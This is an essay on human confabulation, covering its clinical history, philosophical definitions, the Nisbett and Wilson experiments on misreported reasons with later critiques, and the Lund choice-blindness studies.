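# Human confabulation and the question of whether false self-explanations are innocent

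## What confabulation is and how it differs from lying

Confabulation, in its broad modern sense, means giving a false account, often of one's own reasons, without intending to deceive anyone and without being aware that the account is false. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti illustrates it with an invented character, Freya, who is choosing between two nightgowns. Freya takes the one on her right because it is on her right, but she doesn't know that its position influenced her. When someone asks why she chose it, she answers that it is softer, which is true but had nothing to do with her choice.

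Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for patients with damaged memories. Psychologists and philosophers later extended it to healthy people who explain their choices, and some researchers now apply it to AI systems. Calling an explanation a confabulation implies that the speaker was not lying, so it requires more evidence than the fact that the explanation was wrong.

### From false memories to mistaken reasons

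In the late nineteenth century the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with what he called pseudo-reminiscences. Murray and Finocchiaro retell two of the cases in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* A woman who plainly could not get about said she had been out for a walk, and another patient falsely claimed to have met a famous doctor the day before. The underlying amnesia, now known as Korsakoff's syndrome, comes from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, the philosopher William Hirstein traces the technical term to the early 1900s, when the neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke began to write about *Konfabulationen* in such patients. The Latin root means "to talk together", but it contains *fabula*, a story, and Hirstein thinks the neurologists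 had fables in mind.

*Confabulation*, by the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch, includes a 1987 interview with HW, a patient who had widespread frontal-lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. HW said that he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed that this was not bad for four months. When asked how he had managed it, he explained that he and his wife had adopted the children. The interviewer told him that his record showed a marriage of more than thirty years. HW, who had just confirmed that he really believed he had been married for four months, agreed that this was very strange.

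Moscovitch, who calls confabulation "honest lying", classes the four months as a primary confabulation, HW's honest answer to a question. He classes the adoptions as secondary confabulations, which HW produced to reconcile that answer with the children he knew he had. HW pointed out the contradiction himself before the interviewer challenged him, which someone guarding a false story would be unlikely to do, even though the adoption story resembles a cornered liar's excuse.

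Also in 1987, the British psychiatrist Michael Kopelman proposed what is probably still the most widely accepted classification of confabulations, based on how they arise. Patients produce spontaneous confabulations without prompting, and provoked ones in reply to questions or memory tests. Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011) summarise Kopelman's view in *Confabulations (I)*. Spontaneous confabulation, in his view, is uncommon and is associated with amnesia combined with frontal-lobe dysfunction. Provoked confabulation is frequent in amnesic patients and resembles the errors that healthy people make after a long delay, so it may be a normal response to a weak memory.

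Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested the division in 16 amnesic patients. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on their confabulations, and measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions (items that did not belong) in a word-learning test. Each type could occur without the other, so they concluded that the two were separate disorders and not degrees of one. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues are less sure, because some patients fit neither category cleanly and studies comparing the two types have not settled whether they share a mechanism. Clinicians still commonly use the distinction, and *The Character of Confabulation* also applies it to a language model's wrong answers.

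Schnider and colleagues' criterion is also evidence about belief. One of Moscovitch's patients treated the nurses as office staff, and another kept trying to leave the hospital for home in the evening. It is hard to see either as pretending. Freya's answer, like most explanations of one's own choices, is provoked by someone asking why. After she says the nightgown is softer, she has nothing further to do about it. Everyday explanations therefore mostly lack the most persuasive clinical evidence of sincerity, which is that patients act on what they say.

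Meanwhile, the word spread well beyond memory. Hirstein partly credits the neurologist Norman Geschwind, who in 1965 used it for a patient who described things in his field of vision when nothing was there. Other writers applied it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, patients who believe a close relative is an impostor, and split-brain patients, whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Writers also applied it to healthy people. According to Hirstein, some researchers would now keep the term for false memory reports, but a growing number accept the wider use.

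### Rival definitions

The traditional definition of a confabulation is a false report of a memory. Each part of this definition faces counterexamples. A Korsakoff patient who has given the wrong day of the week four times may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and Hirstein would still be inclined to count the answer as a confabulation. Patients also confabulate by pointing or drawing, and they make up many of their stories on the spot, without drawing on any traceable memory. The definition also excludes the patient who denies paralysis and Freya, who is not misremembering anything.

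Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, still treats confabulation as a memory error but does not require the memory to be false. He imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did have it, though no doctor detected it. The memory is true by luck. Bernecker counts it as a confabulation because it does not depend in the right way on anything the person registered in the past. This account handles lucky cases well, but it applies only to memory errors, not to explanations of choices.

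A definition that leaves out memory altogether can be too broad. If any false claim made without intent to deceive were a confabulation, a traveller who misreads a timetable would be confabulating, and so would anyone telling a joke. Hirstein tries to narrow the category with an epistemic definition, one based on what a person knows and has grounds for. On his account, a person confabulates when she makes a claim that she believes and is confident of, but the thought behind it is ill-grounded, and she does not know this but should.

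The conditions reflect a theory that confabulation takes two failures in the brain. First, a system for memory or perception produces a bad answer. Then the executive processes that should check the answer fail to reject it. Hirstein supports this with patients whose damage is further back in the memory system and spares the frontal lobes. They can't remember either, but they freely admit it.

The condition that the speaker *should* know is awkward. Hirstein means "should" as in "a working car should move down the road", and Murray and Finocchiaro object that this makes confabulation a malfunction by definition. It is also unclear what the condition implies for Freya. Her brain works properly but gives her no way to detect the effect of position, so on a strict reading she does not confabulate. Yet Hirstein holds that normal people do confabulate. Bortolotti and Cox, in *Faultless ignorance*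 (2009), add that existing epistemic definitions fail to give sufficient conditions and consider only how confabulation harms the person who does it.

In 2009, Max Coltheart and Martha Turner proposed that someone confabulates if she does not know or cannot access the answer to a question, answers anyway when she could have said that she does not know, and does not intend to deceive the questioner. This definition does not depend on what the speaker should know. Freya and HW both clearly meet it, but a patient who volunteers a false story unasked does not, because it covers only replies to questions. In *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), Coltheart argued that confabulating itself need not come from any impairment. In his view, brain damage produces abnormal experiences, and the patient then explains them out of the same drive for causal understanding that everyone has.

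Bortolotti's own account is meant for everyday cases. It requires that the person is ignorant of some key causes of her attitude or choice, and that she makes an ill-grounded claim about what those causes were. Often she also forms further unsupported beliefs. Someone who chose among identical pairs of stockings and praised the brightness of his pair would do so, but Freya does not, because her nightgown really is the softer one. Bortolotti does not require that the speaker should have known better. She thinks people usually could not have, because they do not know they are missing anything. She also argues that the habit has benefits, since it supports people's sense of being competent and coherent agents. Her account excludes false memories, but she considers them closely related because they also involve a sincere speaker filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible.

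Murray and Finocchiaro go further in the same direction. They take healthy confabulation as the standard case and argue that it makes people more predictable to one another and their relationships more resilient. But they also describe it as a kind of willful ignorance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of honest lying, because someone who stays ignorant because it suits her is not in Freya's position.

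Most of these philosophers prefer to define confabulations as ill-grounded rather than false, because an ill-grounded account can happen to be true. The choice makes little difference in practice. Bortolotti grants that most confabulations are false, and experimenters usually find them by catching a false account. Under all the definitions, the speaker is not trying to deceive anyone.

### Lying, concealment and self-deception

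On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade turns out to be there.

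Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition. Some hold that a person can lie without hoping to fool anybody, as when a guilty witness denies a crime in the face of overwhelming evidence. Others would count a true statement as a lie if the speaker uses it to mislead. The first view still requires the speaker to disbelieve what she says, and the second still requires her to intend to deceive, so a confabulator like Freya, who does neither, is not lying on either view.

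Concealment means withholding or misstating a reason that one has access to, so that others will not learn it. Suppose another shopper took the same nightgown because it was the cheapest but would rather not admit it. If she says that she chose it for its softness, she conceals her reason by lying. If she says only that it is very soft, she conceals her reason just as well without saying anything false. Silence is not a lie either on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Philosophers disagree over whether keeping someone uninformed counts as deceiving them, but for self-explanations that dispute matters less than whether the speaker knows her reason, as this shopper does and Freya does not.

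Self-deception is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description in which a person acquires and keeps a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, out of some motive or emotion, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Intentionalists think self-deceivers set out to mislead themselves, which raises the puzzle of how anyone could be fooled by her own deliberate deception. Their opponents think a wish or a fear is enough to bias how a person treats evidence. In one of the entry's examples, Allison wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties, so she misreads the signs and comes to believe that all is well. She is sincere when she says so, but her mistake is not innocent, because her own motives produced it.

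Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, distinguishes self-deception from plain ignorance because the self-deceiver is at some level aware of information that would lead her to the right belief. Freya has no such information. But confabulation and self-deception can overlap. Bortolotti allows that the true explanation can be unavailable to someone for motivational reasons. She gives the example of a company director who learns at a training workshop how bias affects hiring, refuses to believe it of herself because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian, and goes on giving other reasons for her choices. Bortolotti calls this confabulation, though it could equally be called self-deception. Murphy-Hollies (2024), in *Confabulating Well*, defends confabulation as more than a way of deceiving oneself about one's moral character. But if the director's case counts as confabulation, a sincere confabulation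 is not always blameless.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

To call an explanation a confabulation is to claim both that it is false and that the speaker believed it. Proof that position decided Freya's choice supports only the first claim, because the proof would be the same if she had known about the position's effect and lied.

Falsity is fairly easy to establish for memories, since events like HW's marriage are on record, but nobody keeps a record of reasons. A researcher has to find out what actually produced the choice, typically by changing one factor and seeing whether people choose differently. Even then, a strange answer may not be a false account. Bortolotti describes three people who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that it was the brightest. Roberto was influenced by position and is wrong about his reason. Sylvia actually saw that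 pair as brighter and chose it for that reason, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Swati took "why" as a request to justify her choice, and gave a good reason for buying stockings without claiming that it was why she chose them. Only Roberto clearly confabulates. Bortolotti thinks that most people in the real experiment behind the example were like him, but she does not rule out that some were like Sylvia or Swati.

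Sincerity is harder to establish, because nobody can observe a belief directly, and asking what the speaker stood to gain does not settle much. Moscovitch writes that confabulation usually serves no purpose. Hirstein thinks that memory patients do have a motive to lie, which is to appear normal and healthy, but reports a consensus that they are not lying. If both are right that confabulators are honest, motive alone cannot show it.

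Researchers therefore draw on several kinds of evidence. They check whether the person has a motive to lie, and whether a physical barrier keeps the information from the part of the brain that produces speech. They interview people afterwards to find out whether they suspected anything. They take indirect measures, such as reaction time or pupil size, which might show that a person has registered what she denies. They also look for behaviour that a person would have reason to avoid unless she held the belief. A self-deceiver could pass most of these tests, since she too believes what she says. The indirect measures have the best chance of detecting her self-deception, if some part of her has registered the truth.

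## Nisbett and Wilson: shoppers and students who misreported their reasons

In two small studies in the 1970s, two social psychologists at the University of Michigan asked 430 real people much the same question put to Freya, the invented shopper. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported these studies in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, along with others of their own and a long review of earlier experiments. Researchers who think healthy people confabulate about their reasons still tend to start from this paper.

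Other psychologists had already suggested that people have no direct access to their own higher mental processes, but their data came from perception and memory. People can give their mother's maiden name at once, for example, without being able to say how they retrieved it. Yet they readily give reasons for taking a job or liking a friend. If they don't get those reasons by observing their own thinking, they must get them from somewhere else.

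Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgments, choices and other responses that involve inference, and sometimes they cannot even report that the stimulus or the response existed. Second, when people do report on such effects, they may be applying theories they already held about what causes what, rather than consulting any memory of their mental processes, so that they name an influence if it seems plausible and deny it if it doesn't. Third, people's reports are sometimes correct, but only because their theory happened to fit the case, not because they had direct introspective awareness.

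The first two conclusions contain an "often" and a "may". The third is flat, and it has proved the hardest to defend.

### The experiments

In the stocking study, which looked like a consumer survey, experimenters asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman. A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a position effect. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people through the smell of the garments.

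The evidence that position mattered comes from the group's choices as a whole. The stockings were identical, so quality can't explain why the choices were lopsided. But about one person in four would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no effect, so nobody can show that a particular shopper's explanation was false. Most of the experiments in the paper have this limitation. Researchers later overcame it with choice blindness experiments, in which they secretly swap the thing a person chose and so can identify individual false reports.

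In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were meant to make particular answers more likely in a later word-association task. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, should be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs had the intended effect, on average doubling the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Although nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, they almost never mentioned one when the experimenters asked why they had given each answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

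When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students did agree that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students were really aware of it, so they divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number actually influenced. Suppose that 20 students who learned a pair gave the target answer, against 10 in an equal-sized group who did not learn it. The pair then accounts for about 10 answers. If 5 students say that it influenced them, the ratio is 50%, and if 20 say so, it is 200%. The real ratios varied by word, from 0, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where many more students reported one than can have been affected.

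The review also described a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion while wandering about the room. People then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint.

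Before giving some people the real hint, Maier also gave them a decoy by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint. All of them said the decoy had helped and denied that the real hint, the swinging cord, had played any part. This also casts doubt on the reports of people who correctly named the real hint, since they may have just picked the most likely cause among the things they had seen.

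The study that Nisbett and Wilson found most remarkable used a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half the participants saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both films, but most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their opinion of the man had affected how they judged these traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. Participants denied this. Those who had seen the cold version said instead that his looks, accent and mannerisms had made them like him less. The experimenters asked some participants whether their liking for him had affected their view of his traits, and others whether his traits had affected their liking for him, so no single person explicitly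 reversed cause and effect, but the participants as a group did.

Participants also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, but 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another, 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a passage about the baby's messy crib made no difference to the episode's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact.

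### Plausible causes in place of introspection

People overlooked influences that sound unlikely, such as the position of a garment on a table, and wrongly reported ones that sound likely, such as the noise of a power saw during a film. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people answer a question about what influenced them by judging how plausible each candidate is. Culture teaches people some of their beliefs about what is plausible, either outright (drivers stop because the light is changing) or by implication (people are pleased when someone gives them flowers). They pick up others from experience, although Nisbett and Wilson suspected that we notice regularities mainly where we already expect them. When someone has no theory ready, she can look for a cause that resembles the effect.

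Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, come up with the obvious answer, and then quickly checked that his six worst enemies hadn't been there. He uses private information only for that check, but the whole process may feel to him like introspection.

Most such theories may well be true. People go wrong when they apply a generally sound theory to a case it doesn't fit. They should therefore be right about themselves whenever the real influence is noticeable and plausible. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly give that as the reason.

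### The job applicant and the observer test

If people explain themselves by applying common beliefs about causes, an outsider who shares those beliefs should be able to give the same explanations without having been there. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five things independently. Four were details that the file either mentioned or left out: the applicant's good looks, her superb academic record, a cup of coffee she had spilled over the interviewer's desk, and a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

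The participants then judged how much they liked her, how intelligent she was, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems and how flexible she would be in dealing with them. Afterwards they rated how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Because the researchers had varied the factors across files, they could compare these reports with the true effects. The true effect of the spilled coffee on liking, for example, was the average liking among people whose file included the spill minus the average among people whose file did not.

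A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew that she was quite attractive. The observer test compares people's reports on their own reasons with the guesses of outsiders who know only a description of the situation. In the correlations below, 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

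| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports compared with true effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Nisbett and Bellows had expected participants to do well on intelligence, because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. The observers did just as well on that judgment, and their answers correlated .98 with the true effects. Both groups did about equally poorly on the other three judgments.

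The participants' explanations of why they liked the applicant are the most revealing. Women who had read the file were wrong about what had shaped their impression, and observers who had read nothing were wrong in nearly the same way. If participants had been looking into their own minds, even badly, their reports should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses, or at least contained different mistakes. But the reports and guesses hardly differed. The simplest explanation is that both groups relied on the same ideas about why people like each other.

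The intelligence result is weaker evidence, because two people can reach the same correct answer in different ways. A participant might really have noticed that the academic record impressed her, while an observer might have guessed that it would. Nisbett and Wilson responded with a stricter criterion, under which a correct report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. That seems a reasonable rule for when to credit people with introspection. But failing to beat the observers only leaves a person's introspection unproven, whereas the third conclusion is that it is absent.

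The correlations are also less reliable than they look, because each one compares averages for just five factors. If those five are a sample of the many things that might influence a judgment, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the match between participants and observers falls short of that for sympathy and flexibility. The low accuracy figures are just as uncertain, since a correlation of .14 from five pairs of numbers is compatible with almost anything from complete ignorance to fairly good knowledge. The study is persuasive because the same pattern appeared for three different judgments.

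### Do people ever know more than observers?

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that several of the studies by Nisbett and his associates had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and concluded that participants clearly did have access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Bellows had compared averages, which can hide accurate individual reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant equally less, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the comparison would not show that the readers had judged their own reactions accurately.

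Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position impossible to refute by treating wrong reports as evidence against introspection and right ones as the product of a theory that happened to be correct. Participants could in principle do better than observers in the observer test, which seems to answer the complaint, but Nisbett and Wilson had an explanation for that result too. They accepted that a person may know facts about herself that an observer doesn't, such as that she hates being slapped on the back, or what she was paying attention to at the time. They argued that such facts could make her reports more accurate without letting her observe the mental process itself, so it is hard to say what result would have changed their minds.

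In three later studies, from the 1980s, participants identified the causes of their own behavior more accurately than observers did. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) cites these studies and argues that people often have privileged information about the causes of what they do. Nisbett and Wilson could still attribute this advantage to private facts and deny any access to the process, but the dispute would then be largely about what to call "access". That hardly matters for judging whether a self-explanation is true. People sometimes know things about their own reasons that an outsider could not guess, so the close match between participants and observers in the job-applicant study does not hold in general.

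Two French psychologists, Beauvois and Cambon, repeated part of that study in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (1997). They gave 96 management students a similar file, varying the academic record, the coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. Students who formed an impression did poorly, as in the original study. Their reports correlated only .25 with the true effects, which was not statistically significant, while the memorisers' reports correlated .97.

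Beauvois and Cambon don't think the memorisers had better insight. Both groups gave much the same reports, with a correlation of .85, but the true effects differed. Someone forming an impression makes a string of small judgments while reading and may lose track of what prompted them. A memoriser makes no judgment until the experimenter asks for one, and then probably works it out from her theories about what sort of person spills coffee or has an accident. She uses the same theories to explain the judgment, and this time they are correct because they produced it. The study had no observers, so we don't know whether an outsider would have matched the memorisers. It supports the idea that people can be right about their reasons without special insight, and shows that a small change in the instructions can turn unreliable reports into almost perfect ones.

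In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) tried to explain more generally when reports can be trusted. On their account, people can report information they attended to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer it and are likely to make mistakes. Ericsson and Simon therefore agreed with Nisbett and Wilson about where the false reports come from, but disagreed about how much of mental life the finding covers.

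Ericsson and Simon thought that most of the experiments in the 1977 review were almost bound to produce inference. In one, volunteers who took a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could attribute those symptoms only to the shocks. The experimenter told each volunteer that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed that was. A typical answer was that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon point out that people asked a question in this form are being prompted to hypothesize, and hardly to remember. The volunteer also couldn't remember why he differed from people in another group, because he had never compared himself with them.

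People report their reasons much more accurately when experimenters ask about something specific straight after it happens. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting study in which people gave reasons for where they put each card, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In these tasks, however, people were deliberately looking for a rule and so had one in mind, whereas nobody choosing stockings is thinking of a rule about position. Ericsson and Simon also noticed a neglected detail in Maier's results. The people who did not remember the hint were those who said the solution had come in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. Some people, it seems, remembered the hint and could use it in their explanation.

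Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might report accurately if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a process, told them to pay close attention and coached them in introspection. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, claims to do all three by training people to describe whatever they were experiencing when a beeper sounded. But Hurlburt does not ask people why they are having the experience, so even if the method is accurate, it does not help them report their reasons.

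### A reason and a cause in the stocking study

Newell and Shanks raise a different objection, which they credit to Smith and Miller, that the shoppers in the stocking study may have told the truth.

People usually look along a row from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account confirmed that these shoppers did. Suppose that a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new one as long as it is no worse. No pair is worse than the one before, so she ends up with the fourth. She has judged the pairs on quality throughout, so if she says that she chose on quality, she is correctly reporting her reason, the consideration on which she based her choice. Position was also a cause, because she would have chosen a different pair if they had been arranged differently, but it affected her only by setting the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her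 to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she sees on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people might be carrying over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see, but they did not ask about it. In Newell and Shanks's terms, they failed to ask a relevant question, meaning one about the information people were actually using. To show an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to find that shoppers denied comparing the pairs in sequence.

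*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more generally that sceptics about introspection confuse a mental process with its psychological causes, and then blame introspection for not revealing the causes. It adds that they treat reasoning and looking back after the event as if these were introspection. On this view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and still know nothing about what influenced the comparison.

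How far this rule vindicates the shoppers' explanations depends on what they meant. The rule only requires that the last pair be no worse than the others, but the shoppers had been asked which was best. A shopper who found the pairs tied and then named the last one as best had either come to see it as better or made the difference up. In the first case she resembles Bortolotti's Sylvia, who was wrong about the stockings but right about her reason, and in the second she is confabulating. Her denial that position mattered is also ambiguous. It is true if she thought the interviewer was asking whether she picked the pair because it was on the right, but false if the question was whether she would have chosen differently had the pairs been in another order.

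The rule is only a guess. Some people chose the leftmost pair, which nobody strictly following the rule would do if the stockings all looked the same to her. The rule also doesn't explain the other experiments. A student who names Tide because of "ocean-moon" is not applying a sensible rule about detergents, and the people who credited Maier's decoy were mistaken about which hint had helped them. The stocking study is Nisbett and Wilson's most famous but one of their least secure, and if it were the only evidence, it would be fair to doubt that they had found any confabulation.

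Newell and Shanks go on to argue that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decision making in general, and other researchers have objected to this broader claim. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established the existence of an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the point about poor measurement but think the review understates the evidence. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, add that a person can know what influenced her decision without having known it when she decided. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede that after deciding, people may construct some of the knowledge they report. So even if the shopper who says "quality" did choose on quality, her answer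 doesn't prove that she remembers doing so, because she might have said the same thing had she chosen at random.

### Were the participants sincere?

Nisbett and Wilson say much less about whether people believed their reports than about whether the reports were false. They concede that in some studies participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and they give the position study as an example. A shopper who suspected that she had chosen a pair only because it was last might well conceal this by praising the knit.

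This concession is serious because the observer test can't resolve the doubt it raises. Someone hiding an embarrassing reason will naturally offer a respectable one, which is what an observer would guess. From a close match between participants' reports and observers' guesses, we can infer that the reports contain no inside information, but not whether the participants had none or were keeping it to themselves.

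There are only hints about whether the shoppers were sincere. None of them mentioned position unprompted, although it would hardly have been embarrassing to say "they all looked the same, so I took the last one." Their worried glances suggest that they found the idea of a position effect bizarre. Nisbett and Wilson also argue that people who knew about such an effect would correct for it, so it would disappear. That argument is less convincing here, since a shopper who has nothing at stake and sees no difference between the stockings has no reason to correct anything. Most of the shoppers were probably sincere, because they could not have concealed the influence of position without first suspecting it, and few people do.

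Other studies give better evidence, because the false answer was no more flattering than the true one. Someone who wanted credit for solving Maier's problem alone would deny that either hint had helped. The people who saw the decoy instead credited the wrong hint, which is consistent with an honest mistake. Similarly, someone trying to appear fair-minded would be unlikely to say that a man's foreign accent had made her like him less. It would sound better to admit that she disliked him and that this had affected her view of his accent. The students who said "Tide" also had no obvious reason to hide the influence of the word pairs, and a third of them agreed that the pairs had influenced them as soon as someone suggested it.

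The false claims of influence are harder to interpret. In the film study, the experimenter apologised for the noise and then asked whether it had affected the ratings, and some students may have said yes out of politeness. Nisbett and Wilson admit that participants could have been responding to what they thought the experimenter expected, so the 55% may include people who did not believe the noise had affected them.

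Nisbett and Wilson also admit that the influences were often necessary for a response without being sufficient for it, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. The word pairs raised the target answers from 10% to 20%, so about half the students who gave a target answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be the full explanation for those students and part of it for the others, since a word pair about the sea could hardly have brought Tide to mind if they had never heard of the brand. The others' reports are incomplete, and whether they are also false depends on whether "because" means "mainly because".

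Finally, Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose many of the situations because they expected participants to be wrong, so their results can show how people misreport their reasons but not how often they do so in ordinary life. They reply that they failed to pick such cases. Most of the influences they had expected to work had no effect, many that they had expected to do nothing worked, and overall they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they rigged the results, and it fits their theory rather well, since it suggests that the psychologists were also relying on plausible beliefs about what influences people. But situations chosen for their difficulty are still not a fair sample of everyday explanations.

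Nisbett and Wilson did not extend their scepticism to all self-knowledge, which people who cite the paper to excuse a false explanation could easily miss. They thought that a person knows her current sensations and what she is attending to, that she knows her emotions and plans better than any observer could, and that she may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. A shopper may honestly not know that an item's position swayed her, but nothing in the 1977 paper suggests that a shopper who chose a nightgown for its price and praised its softness didn't know her own reason.

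## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 a group based mainly at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to identify individual false explanations, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their shoppers. The researchers let people choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people explained the choice without objecting. The researchers called this failure to notice the mismatch "choice blindness."

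The researchers know which face each person chose, but it is much harder to tell whether she believed her explanation. She may have noticed nothing wrong. She may also have felt unsure and trusted the card over her own memory, or noticed the swap and thought it rude to mention it.

### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told their 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. On each trial the experimenter held up two greyscale photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials he then asked the participant to explain the choice, which participants knew would happen, but not when.

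Each participant saw 15 pairs. For the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the experimenter hid a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face of the pair. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. The swap took about two seconds. For comparison, the experimenter also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap.

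Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The researchers also varied how much the swapped faces looked alike. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and the other set 3.4.

The analysis covered 354 swaps, after excluding two participants who saw through badly performed tricks. Participants noticed 46 swaps (13%) at the time, counting any sign of suspicion as well as outright accusations. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot.

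Including everything participants mentioned in interviews afterwards raised the overall detection rate to at most 26%. That is probably too high for unsuspecting people, because anyone who catches one swap starts watching for the next. When the researchers excluded all trials after a person's first detection, the rate was significantly lower.

Inattention can't fully explain why people miss the swaps. In an earlier computer version with male faces, the same team tracked the eyes of 18 participants and confirmed that they looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining. The participants still missed nearly two-thirds of the swaps.

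### What people said about the wrong face

People explained choices they had not made in much the same way as choices they had. Johansson and his co-workers had independent raters compare explanations given after a swap with those given on ordinary trials, without knowing which were which. The two sets contained about as many "I don't know" answers and about as much laughter. They were also similar in length, averaging 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise. The raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain they were. After a swap, people questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the explanations.

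The researchers mention a radical interpretation of this similarity, that people may be confabulating on the ordinary trials too. The similarity doesn't prove that, because an explanation of 30 or 40 characters is barely a sentence, and a true remark about someone's eyes sounds much like a false one. But it does mean that a listener could not have told from a person's manner whether she was explaining her real choice.

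The content of the explanations is more informative. If a man chose a blonde woman, was handed a photograph of a dark-haired woman and said he chose her for her dark hair, he cannot be describing his original choice. Johansson and colleagues classed such explanations as specific confabulations, and counted them only when all three raters agreed that the feature appeared only in the face the participant had not chosen.

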